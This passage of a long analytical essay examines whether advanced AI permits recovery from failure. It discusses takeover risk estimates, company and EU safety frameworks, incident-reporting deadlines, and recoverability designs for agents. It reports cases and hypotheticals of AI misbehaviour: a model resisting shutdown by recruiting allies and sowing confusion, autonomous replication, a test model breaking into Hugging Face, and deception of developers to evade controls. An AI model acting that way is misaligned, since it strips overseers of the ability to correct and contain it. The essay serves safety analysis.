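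Yudkowsky accepts that the last of these would be a success. He says a large group of AIs as capable as human geniuses would be a victory if it could stabilise the world and was wise enough to notice when it could not make its successor safe. But people would also have to listen to it. Kokotajlo reports that in several of his group's war games, AIs told the heads of their companies that they could not reliably align the next model, and the players running the companies overruled them because of competition. War games are weak evidence of what real executives would do, although the players' reasons also apply to real companies.

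One commenter proposed dropping the language of tries and treating the problem as a race between drift and correction. A system goes off course at some rate, people bring it back at some rate, and they lose control if the drift stays faster for too long. On this account, Viking 1 failed because the rate of correction fell to zero, and Mars Observer because nobody could see the drift. France misjudged both rates, since the Germans advanced faster and the French responded more slowly than expected.

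This can be written as an equation. Let x be how far the system is off course, v the rate of drift, c the rate at which people can correct it, and B the point of no return. While the system is off course,

dx/dt = v − c

and once x reaches B, c falls to zero. Suppose people can correct 10 units of drift a month, the drift starts at 2 units a month and doubles every three months, and B is 20 units. For almost seven months people correct every error as it arises, and x stays at zero. Then the drift overtakes them, and the system reaches the point of no return less than four months later. After six months, the developer would have a perfect record and less than five months left.

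The commenter notes that advanced AI could affect both rates, because it may act faster than people can respond, interfere with correction, and hide its drift. It could also change its behaviour in response to the controller, which ordinary control theory does not allow for. The restatement replaces an argument about the word "first" with quantities that people could try to estimate, but it does not settle the dispute, since nobody knows v and c for future systems.

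The kind of evidence people collect also matters. Another commenter imagines physicists who fear that a nuclear bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. Surviving the explosion of a bomb a tenth of that size, and then one a fifth of that size, would not show that the full-sized bomb is safe. Small explosions would help if the physicists used them to measure how heat spreads through air and could then calculate the size at which the danger begins. Reactor designers have a theory that lets them do this kind of calculation for prompt criticality, but AI developers have no comparable theory of when a model would turn against them.

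Experience with similar systems can still reduce the rate of failure. A former aerospace engineer recalled in the same discussion that about half of the early CubeSats, small satellites that universities and start-ups build from standard parts, never made contact or were lost within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20 per cent, partly because builders could buy components that had already flown. That rate would still be far too high for something that people can attempt only once.

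Developers could test how well their knowledge carries over from one model to the next by predicting how their safety methods will perform on each new model, then publishing the results. If these predictions often failed, people would have little reason to trust them across a much larger gap. If they usually succeeded, Yudkowsky's comparison with Mars Observer would be somewhat weaker, but his point about systems that can tell when a betrayal would succeed would still apply.

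Kokotajlo describes two ways to avoid a first critical try without abandoning advanced AI. Testing the model in very realistic, similar situations would make the real try less of a first, as long as the model could not tell it was being tested. Layers of monitoring and backup, and incentives for AIs to cooperate, would make the try less critical.

### Whether small failures are always good news

If people learn from failures they survive, they have some reason to welcome small ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue along similar lines in *AI Safety* that if a failure is bound to happen, it is better for it to happen while the AI is weak, so a safety measure that postpones it may do harm.

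They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse. The corresponding argument about AI has four premises.

1. A safety failure will occur. By a failure, the philosophers mean an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
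2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. AI will probably be more powerful at its first failure if people provide safety measures than if they do not.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

Conclusion: people should not provide safety measures for AI.

Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They give three replies to the objection that safety will improve faster than the danger grows: every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve while destruction needs no precision, and even a temporary lapse could be disastrous once AI is very powerful. They think the same problems limit attempts to reduce the damage after a failure, though they don't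 object to ordinary measures such as developing antiviral drugs. They also concede that handholds on the cliff might be a good idea, because the climber could use them to slow her fall.

Premise 1 is the weakest. The three replies support the claim that safety will never be perfect, but imperfect safety makes a failure certain only if people go on making AI more powerful indefinitely. People could instead scale back AI's power, as a climber can come down. Cappelen and colleagues themselves suggest exploring the response that people might choose not to build extremely powerful AI.

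To calculate the effect of dropping premise 1, suppose that people develop AI for five years, or until the first failure if that comes sooner. A failure in the first year does 1 unit of damage, and the damage doubles for each year the failure is delayed. If p is the chance of failure each year, the chance that the first failure comes in year n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and that failure does 2ⁿ⁻¹ units of damage.

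| Chance of failure each year | Chance of no failure in five years | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1.5 |
| 30 per cent | 17 per cent | 3.3 |
| 10 per cent | 59 per cent | 2.2 |
| 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 0.3 |

Cutting the yearly risk from 75 per cent to 30 per cent more than doubles the expected damage, as the argument implies. Even at 10 per cent, people do worse than they would with hardly any safety measures. At 1 per cent they do much better, because they will probably finish the five years without a failure. The argument is therefore a good warning about weak safety measures that encourage developers to continue, but it does not count against measures that stop development or are strong enough to last until it stops.

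A serious accident may teach people more than a mild one, so postponing the first failure could make later ones less likely. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to each later climb. But they admit that they have no conclusive argument against someone who thinks a serious first failure, unlike a mild one, would end all climbing for good.

A small failure helps only if people respond to it well. After its 2011 error, Knight Capital corrected only the system involved, and it suffered a far larger loss the next year. An AI developer that trains away one visible symptom and then builds a stronger model may similarly leave the underlying problem in place, where it could cause a larger failure.

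### Christiano's estimate in November 2026

In 2022, Christiano argued that people could learn a great deal before the first critical try, but he now worries that they have little time left to do so. He gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as humans do now, and that even the US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

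In an interview published on 16 November, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. He was speaking as a private citizen, and pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Those results are good evidence that capabilities are growing quickly, but the step from that growth to a 10 per cent risk of takeover is one expert's judgement, and nobody can check it against past cases.

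His reasons are as much about the response as about the AI. He doubts that companies have mature enough risk assessment and governance to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. An AI could also slow the response. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that an AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether the AI, a technology company or the government was to blame.

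Two commentators who responded within days mostly amplified the warning. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, gave Christiano's words considerable weight because of his experience, and said they reinforced a recent shift towards expecting enormous changes within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a similar figure for three years in which companies take no proactive steps. These figures are compatible with 10 per cent for the next year, because they cover different periods and conditions. A constant risk of 10 per cent a year would give about 27 per cent over three years, and reaching 50 per cent would take about 21 per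 cent a year.

Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, he argues, if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its work and race ahead. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had raised the related objection that any ban on AI may itself allow only one attempt, because the cautious companies might be unable to catch up if less responsible developers ignored it. Better security would partly answer this objection, but it would not stop a rival from making the same discoveries independently. Christiano admits that few people share his view. He thinks fixing security would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve, so it might not be finished before superintelligence arrives.

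## How AI companies and regulators sort harms by recoverability

Companies and regulators have to decide now which harms a developer must prepare for before releasing a model and which it may deal with as they appear, even though researchers have not agreed on whether advanced AI allows a second attempt. OpenAI bases this decision partly on whether people could recover from the harm.

### OpenAI's five criteria

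OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely, and prepares tests and safeguards in advance, if the risk meets five criteria. It adapted these partly from a framework by Meta.

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
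- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale described above.
- Net new: people could not already cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, its severe harms are either "immediately felt" or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

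Three areas qualify as what OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, or AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must have them during development too.

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because the resulting acceleration could be hard to follow and possibly irremediable. One sign of Critical capability is that AI cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If a safety review took six weeks, the next generation would arrive before reviewers finished reviewing the previous one. Unlike the fifth criterion, this threshold compares the speed of the danger with the speed of the response.

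Persuasion did not meet all of OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI does not say which one it fails, and the reason may be the severity of the harm as much as its speed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other measures for persuasion, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

A harm fails the fifth criterion only if people would not feel it immediately and could repair it. These are roughly two of the four conditions for recoverability, so it is reasonable to leave such a harm to monitoring and response. But the criterion does not cover whether anyone would notice the harm or whether the means of correction would survive, although one could argue that a remedy is not "feasible" if the failure has disabled it.

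For harms outside the five criteria, OpenAI relies on monitoring, but it also trains models to refuse some requests and bans some uses. The framework requires no capability threshold for these harms, so a problem that the other measures miss will usually be found only when the model is in use. One example is the sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI began rolling out nine days after publishing the framework.

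The plausibility criterion also excludes every unidentified hazard, because nobody can trace a causal path from something nobody has thought of. An earlier version of the framework had a category for "unknown unknowns". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, welcomes the category's removal, arguing that it never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it. The argument is fair, but the removal makes the response after release more important. In the same revision, OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority than continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Such attempts can show that a safeguard fails, but a drill also shows how long staff take to react when it does. The company still lists its monitoring teams' response times as possible evidence.

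### Slow harms and unmeasurable harms

Suppose a model helps people make a substance that, like asbestos, kills decades after exposure. Nobody feels the harm immediately, but it meets the fifth criterion, which covers instantaneous or irremediable harm, because no treatment can reverse it. A test that required the harm to be instantaneous would have excluded it. The definition also starts from the moment the outcome happens, so a developer cannot call the harm remediable just because someone might have stopped it earlier.

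The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also meet the fifth criterion, if they are right that it could become irreversible. It would probably fail the measurability criterion, because no test of a single model closely tracks the effects of thousands of companies adopting many models over twenty years.

A nuclear explosion is instantaneous and irremediable. Yet OpenAI places nuclear and radiological capabilities in its Research Categories, a second group for which it is still developing tests and descriptions of the threat. It explains that it cannot fully study the risk alone because much of the necessary information is classified, and that fissile material is hard to obtain. Its models should still refuse dangerous questions about building weapons.

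The Research Categories also include autonomous replication, the ability of a model to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. A failure here could disable the means of correcting it. In 2025, OpenAI judged that its account of the threat was too immature for a Tracked Category, and it lists converting the area into a Tracked Category as its response.

Whether a harm can be repaired depends on the harm and the available means of response, not on whether developers can measure it. OpenAI could reply that a threshold can't trigger a safeguard if nobody can measure when it has been crossed, and that the research is meant to produce the missing tests. That explains why the company has no threshold, but it doesn't justify relying on monitoring until those tests exist.

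### OpenAI's revisions in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document to explain how it meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document did not replace the framework's five criteria.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, does not use the five criteria to identify risks. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold is also lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model that contributed to one death in each of 60 separate incidents would not reach that threshold, so the threshold is a poor measure of harms that build up slowly.

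Manipulation is therefore back on the list, but OpenAI says that monitoring after release may address it better than tests beforehand. This is reasonable, because an influence campaign may use hundreds of accounts to post messages that each look harmless, and investigators can see the pattern only across the whole service. But monitoring may come too late to protect an election. If investigators close the accounts a week after the vote, they stop the campaign but don't restore the result that voters would otherwise have chosen. A court can annul an election, as Romania's did in December 2024, but this is rare and costly.

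Two events in the summer led OpenAI to announce further changes. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its capabilities. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have Critical cyber capability.

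OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above a set capability level. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

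OpenAI now gives targets for parts of its response time. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from November, OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction.

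If each step takes its full time, stopping the model takes just over an hour, of which the 35 seconds are about 1 per cent. That is longer than Knight Capital's failure, which lasted 45 minutes. The hour starts when the monitoring system detects the activity, so any delay in detection adds to it. OpenAI has removed the human decision for one danger, so work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a training process has reached the internet.

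OpenAI promised in August to develop the Preparedness Framework further, but it does not appear to have replaced the five criteria. In September, its *Path to Astra* used the existing framework to designate Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber capability. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then make part of the safety argument before the model is finished. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

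### The EU code of practice

The EU treats speed and permanence as reasons to take a risk more seriously, but requires neither. Its rules for the most capable AI models are in the AI Act, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

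*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "systemic risk" for the risks a developer must assess. Such a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model.

The code then lists contributing characteristics, which support treating a risk as systemic. Two of them correspond closely to conditions for recoverability. One is high velocity, meaning the risk may materialise faster than people can mitigate it. The other is harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, including changes that people could undo only with extraordinary effort. The rest concern whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, whether it sets off other risks, and whether a few people or events could cause it.

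The EU code's definition of velocity is better than OpenAI's "immediately felt" because it compares the speed of the harm with the speed of the response. A danger that takes three months to develop counts as fast if the remedy takes six months. The code also allows for partial reversibility. But it has no rule for weighing the characteristics, so two developers could study the same slow, permanent harm and disagree about whether it is systemic.

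Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI adopted the same four in its Frontier Governance Framework. The protection may come late for older models, since developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

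### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Two of them, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, choose which risks to cover mainly by severity and by how a model could cause the harm. Neither has an explicit test for inclusion like OpenAI's fifth criterion.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the threats they pose and the safeguards in place. These reports give outsiders a regular chance to notice that an old safety argument no longer holds. But if a weakness appears the day after a report, outsiders may wait six months to read about it, so the reports suit slow changes in risk much better than sudden failures.

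The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy also set a speed requirement for models that could help people make certain weapons. The company had to show that it would find and fix ways around its safeguards promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability to cause catastrophe. This correctly tied the time allowed to the attacker's progress, but left Anthropic to estimate how fast that progress would be.

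The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind set such a level for harmful manipulation, covering models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Developers can therefore prepare for at least some slow harms, although a test with a few hundred volunteers may poorly predict the effects on millions of users.

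Google DeepMind may update the safety case after release if monitoring shows a need, but it sets no deadline. For models that might reason about undermining human control, it proposes automated monitoring of their written reasoning. It accepts that this monitoring may stop being enough once models can reason in ways people cannot monitor.

### What reporting deadlines can achieve

Regulators have set firmer time limits than the companies have, but for reporting an incident and not for correcting it.

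| Rules | Incident | First report due | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | learns that its model was involved |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | learns that its model was involved |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | learns that its model was involved |
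| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | learns that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours | determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident happened |

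None of these deadlines prevents a developer from acting sooner. They limit how long a developer can take to tell officials after discovering an incident. Any delay in discovery adds to the time before officials can warn other companies, protect the public or order a response. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. If a developer took that long to discover a reportable incident and then used California's full 15 days, officials would learn of it 87 days after it happened.

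Official help could still matter for a harm that grows over months. If the harm rate doubles every 30 days, it rises by about 40 per cent during a 15-day wait. If it doubles every day, it rises about 33,000-fold, and the report will arrive far too late. Even a 24-hour reporting limit would not have helped with a failure like Knight Capital's. A report after five days cannot recall stolen weights either, although it can warn others to prepare for their use.

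The two-day rule applies to disruption that is already irreversible, so a report filed under it cannot help anyone reverse the disruption. The report can still help officials contain the consequences, for example by isolating a second power grid that uses the same software.

Supporters of these rules can reply that reports are meant for learning from incidents as well as responding to emergencies. The aviation reporting system exists so that other airlines can learn from one airline's near miss, and a report that arrives after two weeks can still serve that purpose. A longer deadline may even help, because investigators will know more about the cause. Under the EU code, a developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. California's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027.

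People can learn from a failure to prevent the next one only if they survive it, so precursors are the most valuable thing to report. Most of the EU's categories apply only after serious harm has happened. However, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from a group of law firms, explains that a report must include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. California goes further in one respect by counting it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

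Companies can also disclose precursors that no law covers. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and began introducing a new process for reporting such problems internally.

### Misuse through a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, and customers send it requests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological, chemical and cyber misuse of hosted models is relatively low-stakes, because small misuse will probably happen before large misuse, people will notice it, and the developer can then withdraw the model.

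OpenAI relies on a similar idea. One claim it may use to justify releasing a High-capability model is that monitors will stop malicious users before they cause an unacceptable scale of harm. This claim makes sense, even for risks that qualified for being instantaneous or irremediable, if the misuse takes much longer than the harm it leads to. A hacker may question a model for weeks before an attack that lasts minutes, so monitors have many chances to act while the harm can still be prevented. If a project takes 50 conversations and a monitor has an independent 5 per cent chance of flagging each one, it has a 92 per cent chance of flagging at least one.

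The low-stakes argument also needs small misuse to be common compared with large misuse. Let p be the probability that a given misuse is large, and q the probability that the developer notices a small one and withdraws the model. Small misuses that go unnoticed change nothing, so the probability that a large misuse comes before the withdrawal is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If one misuse in a thousand is large and the developer catches a fifth of the small ones, the chance that a large misuse happens before the developer catches a small one is about 0.5 per cent. If one in ten is large and the developer still catches a fifth of the small ones, the chance is about 36 per cent. If one in a thousand is large but the developer catches only one small case in a hundred, the chance is about 9 per cent.

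The formula assumes that the developer withdraws the whole model after the first misuse it catches. A company is much more likely to ban the user, as OpenAI's list of safeguards suggests. Other users can keep using the model, and the banned one may open a new account. Each ban is useful, but the cumulative risk of a large misuse keeps growing for as long as the model stays available.

The argument is most convincing for cybercrime, where many attackers try many targets and early victims complain, and weaker for biological weapons. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* itself notes that for some capabilities misuse by even a single team is unacceptable, and that the record of past models is probably weak evidence about a sophisticated team attacking a new one. Such a team has good reason to avoid small crimes that would attract attention.

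Withdrawal can also come too late even when the developer notices in time to stop the attack from being launched through its service. A user who has saved a working method no longer needs the model, and a thief who has copied the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. A banned user can switch to a competitor's model if it is equally capable and monitored less closely.

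## What a safety argument needs when harm cannot be undone

If withdrawing a model would come too late to prevent irreversible harm, the developer needs a safety argument that does not rely on monitoring and response. The developer often has to make this argument without knowing what the hazard is.

### A circular argument, and the best reply to it

Developers appeal to monitoring mainly to cover hazards that nobody has identified. But each of the four conditions for recoverability is a claim about the hazard, so a developer can have evidence for them only if it has already partly identified the hazard. Otherwise it is assuming that the conditions hold, which is what it needs to show.

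Suppose a company tells a reviewer that it cannot predict how its new model will fail, but that staff will catch any problem within a day. To show that a day is soon enough, the company has to describe the problem. It might point out that earlier models gave bad advice, which did little damage in a day. But that evidence only covers failures of the same kind, and the company has said it cannot predict the kind of failure.

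The best reply is to argue from what the system can reach and change. A developer may not know why a program will fail, but may know that it can write to only one folder and has no network connection. Whatever causes the failure, even something nobody imagined, the damage stays in that folder, and a developer with a copy of the folder can restore it. A reviewer can check this claim before release by inspecting the system. *Revisable by Design* similarly argues that the share of an AI agent's actions in a task that are reversible depends on the agent's tools, so a developer can know that share before the task begins.

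*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes software from Amazon that formalizes part of this argument. L3M runs AI agents and issues a token for each kind of authority an agent has, such as writing to a certain folder or using the network. A tool without the right token cannot carry out the operation. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page may therefore change the model's requests, but not its permissions. A person grants the first agent its authority, and that agent cannot give any agent it creates more authority than it has itself. Several such properties have computer-checked proofs. One is that, under the default settings, a tool always goes to review if its effects are irreversible and no token confines them.

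The proofs rest on modest assumptions, but an unidentified hazard could lie in any of them. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a file tool cannot name a path outside its permitted folders, but the software has to check at run time for links that lead elsewhere. They rely on how the program is built, not on a theorem, to stop anyone from forging a token. Their proof that the system can restore an edited file assumes that the storage software returns the same data it saved.

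L3M also lets an agent take an action without review, even an irreversible one, if a token has limited the action's reach in advance, as with a request to an approved website. If the agent sends private data there by mistake, the leak reaches only that site, but the company cannot take the data back. The developer still has to show that the harm possible within that limit is acceptable.

### An agent with a database, an email account and a payment account

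A small company might use an AI agent to handle orders. The agent can change the customer database, send email and pay suppliers. The company wants to show, without listing every possible failure, that it could cope with any of them.

The argument works best for the database. Every night the company copies it to a server that the agent cannot access. If the agent deletes or alters records, for whatever reason, staff can restore the latest copy and lose at most a day's changes. The company needs evidence that the agent really has no access to the copies and that staff have successfully restored one. The company also has to notice the damage in time. If it keeps each copy for 30 days and the agent has been altering prices unnoticed for 40 days, every remaining copy contains wrong prices. Observability still matters, but the company can now test a specific requirement, that staff would find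 altered records within 30 days.

Keeping a copy of a private file does not help if the agent reveals its contents. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules for agents, a developer who has saved a copy may treat an edit to the file as reversible, but the copy does not justify treating payments, changes to access rights or disclosures as reversible.

Email is harder, because the company cannot recall a message that someone has read. Limiting the agent to 20 messages a day would not be enough, since one message could carry the whole customer database. The company could also block attachments and long messages, and require a person to approve any new address. The agent could still mislead or insult 20 existing customers a day, but the company might accept that risk.

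A payment is also hard to reverse, since the recipient may refuse to return it, but the company can cap the loss. If the bank limits total payments to £200 a day and staff check the account weekly, the agent can lose up to £1,400 before anyone looks. If the account holds only £1,000 and the agent cannot add to it, the loss cannot exceed £1,000 even if nobody checks, so the safety argument no longer depends on monitoring.

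The agent can do more with the three accounts together than reviewing each one separately would suggest. It could email a colleague to ask for a higher payment limit. It could also send customers false bank details, so that they lose money without the agent using the company's payment account. The company therefore has to consider what people and other programs might do in response to the agent's messages.

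Some of a tool's outside effects are easy to miss. In Waghmare and Sufi's test on recorded attacks, their rule covered 11 harmful actions that the simpler rule missed, in every case because it treated fetching a web page as a way to leak data. An agent can do this by, for example, putting the data in the address it requests. An AI system that helped to rate the tools made a similar mistake. It rated a browser search tool as having no outside effect because it missed an option for saving the results to a file.

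The argument from reach fails if the developer is wrong about what the system can reach. For example, Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems because a set-up mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The argument also weakens as models become more capable, because they may find a flaw in the software that confines them, or persuade a person to do what they cannot do themselves. It is strong for an agent that sorts invoices, but much weaker for a model that is good at breaking into computers, or for a chatbot that advises millions of people, even if the chatbot has no tools.

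### Six options and the evidence for each

If a harm would be fast, hidden or permanent, a developer has six options.

| Option | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the failure | Train a model that cannot help design a pathogen | The failure will not happen even in conditions that nobody tested |
| Limit what it can affect | Keep only £1,000 in the agent's account | The limit holds whatever the system does, and people can accept a loss of that size |
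| Make it recoverable | Save a copy before each change | Staff have restored copies successfully, the system cannot damage them, and no outsider will have acted on the change |
| Slow it down | Hold large payments for two days | The delay exceeds the longest likely response time, and someone checks during it |
| Act on precursors | Stop work when a model first tries to escape a test | The precursor shares a cause with the serious failure, comes early enough, and will lead managers to stop |
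| Do not proceed | Keep the model unreleased | Holding back avoids the harm, and people can accept what they give up |

Prevention needs the most evidence because the developer has to show that something will not happen. Clymer and colleagues divide AI safety arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that it could not do so under the restrictions placed on it (control), or that it would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness). The fourth kind, deference, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to trust.

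An inability argument is the most practical while models are weak. A red team lists ways that a model or its users could cause a catastrophe, then designs tasks that anyone capable of carrying out those plans could do. If the model fails the tasks even after training on examples of how to do them, it probably could not carry out the plans. Clymer and colleagues admit that a red team is unlikely to think of every plan. They expect developers to move on to the other arguments as models improve, but think that showing a powerful model to be trustworthy will probably require fundamental research advances. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

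It is easier to prove that the damage is limited if the limit does not depend on the AI system's cooperation. For example, the bank enforces the cap on the agent's payments, just as the fuel in some research reactors ends a burst of power without anyone intervening.

Developers can make failures recoverable mainly inside their own systems. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough information before every destructive action to reverse it, but notes that this cannot recall sent emails or published messages, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that searches for actions that would undo what an agent plans to do. If the agent could only compensate for an action, the action's score falls with the amount left unrestored. Actions with outside effects score zero. The scores are useful for deciding which actions to block, but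 they depend on weights that someone has to choose.

Even a standard way to undo an action may fail in unusual conditions. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, did not restore everything if the user had been in the middle of combining two versions. A developer should therefore test recovery from unusual states as well as normal ones.

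Slowing a failure helps only if someone uses the extra time. Acting on precursors requires managers to decide in advance which warnings will make them stop, because once a warning appears they may explain it away, as NASA did with the eroded O-rings. Acting on precursors is also the hardest option to justify for an unidentified hazard, since nobody knows where the point of no return is. The developer would have to stop well before the earliest plausible point.

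### Why very small probabilities are fragile

A developer that relies on prevention alone usually has to claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) gives the general rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. For AI that might threaten the human species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of about one in ten million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight.

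Claims of such low probabilities are hard to trust. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of about one in 100,000 that a space shuttle launch would end in catastrophe, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22 per cent if the engineers were right, compared with about one in 4,000 if the risk per launch was one in 100,000.

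Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a figure is fragile even when the calculation behind it looks sound. An expert's estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is correct. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be one in 1,000. The total is

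0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so a more favourable calculation would barely reduce it. If the report's figure were one in a trillion, the total risk would still be about one in a million.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though the calculations were simple and lives depended on them.

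Flaws can enter an argument in three places. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew about heat from radioactive decay. The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The calculation may also contain a mistake, like the mix-up of imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999.

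Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same form. A safety analysis for an American collider put this risk below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent. The collider had already run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found that the analysis had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, which still supported the original conclusion.

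This example shows why P(X | not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw. If the risk under a flawed argument were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the first example would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that P(X | not A) is the hardest probability to estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also concludes that the total risk from the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

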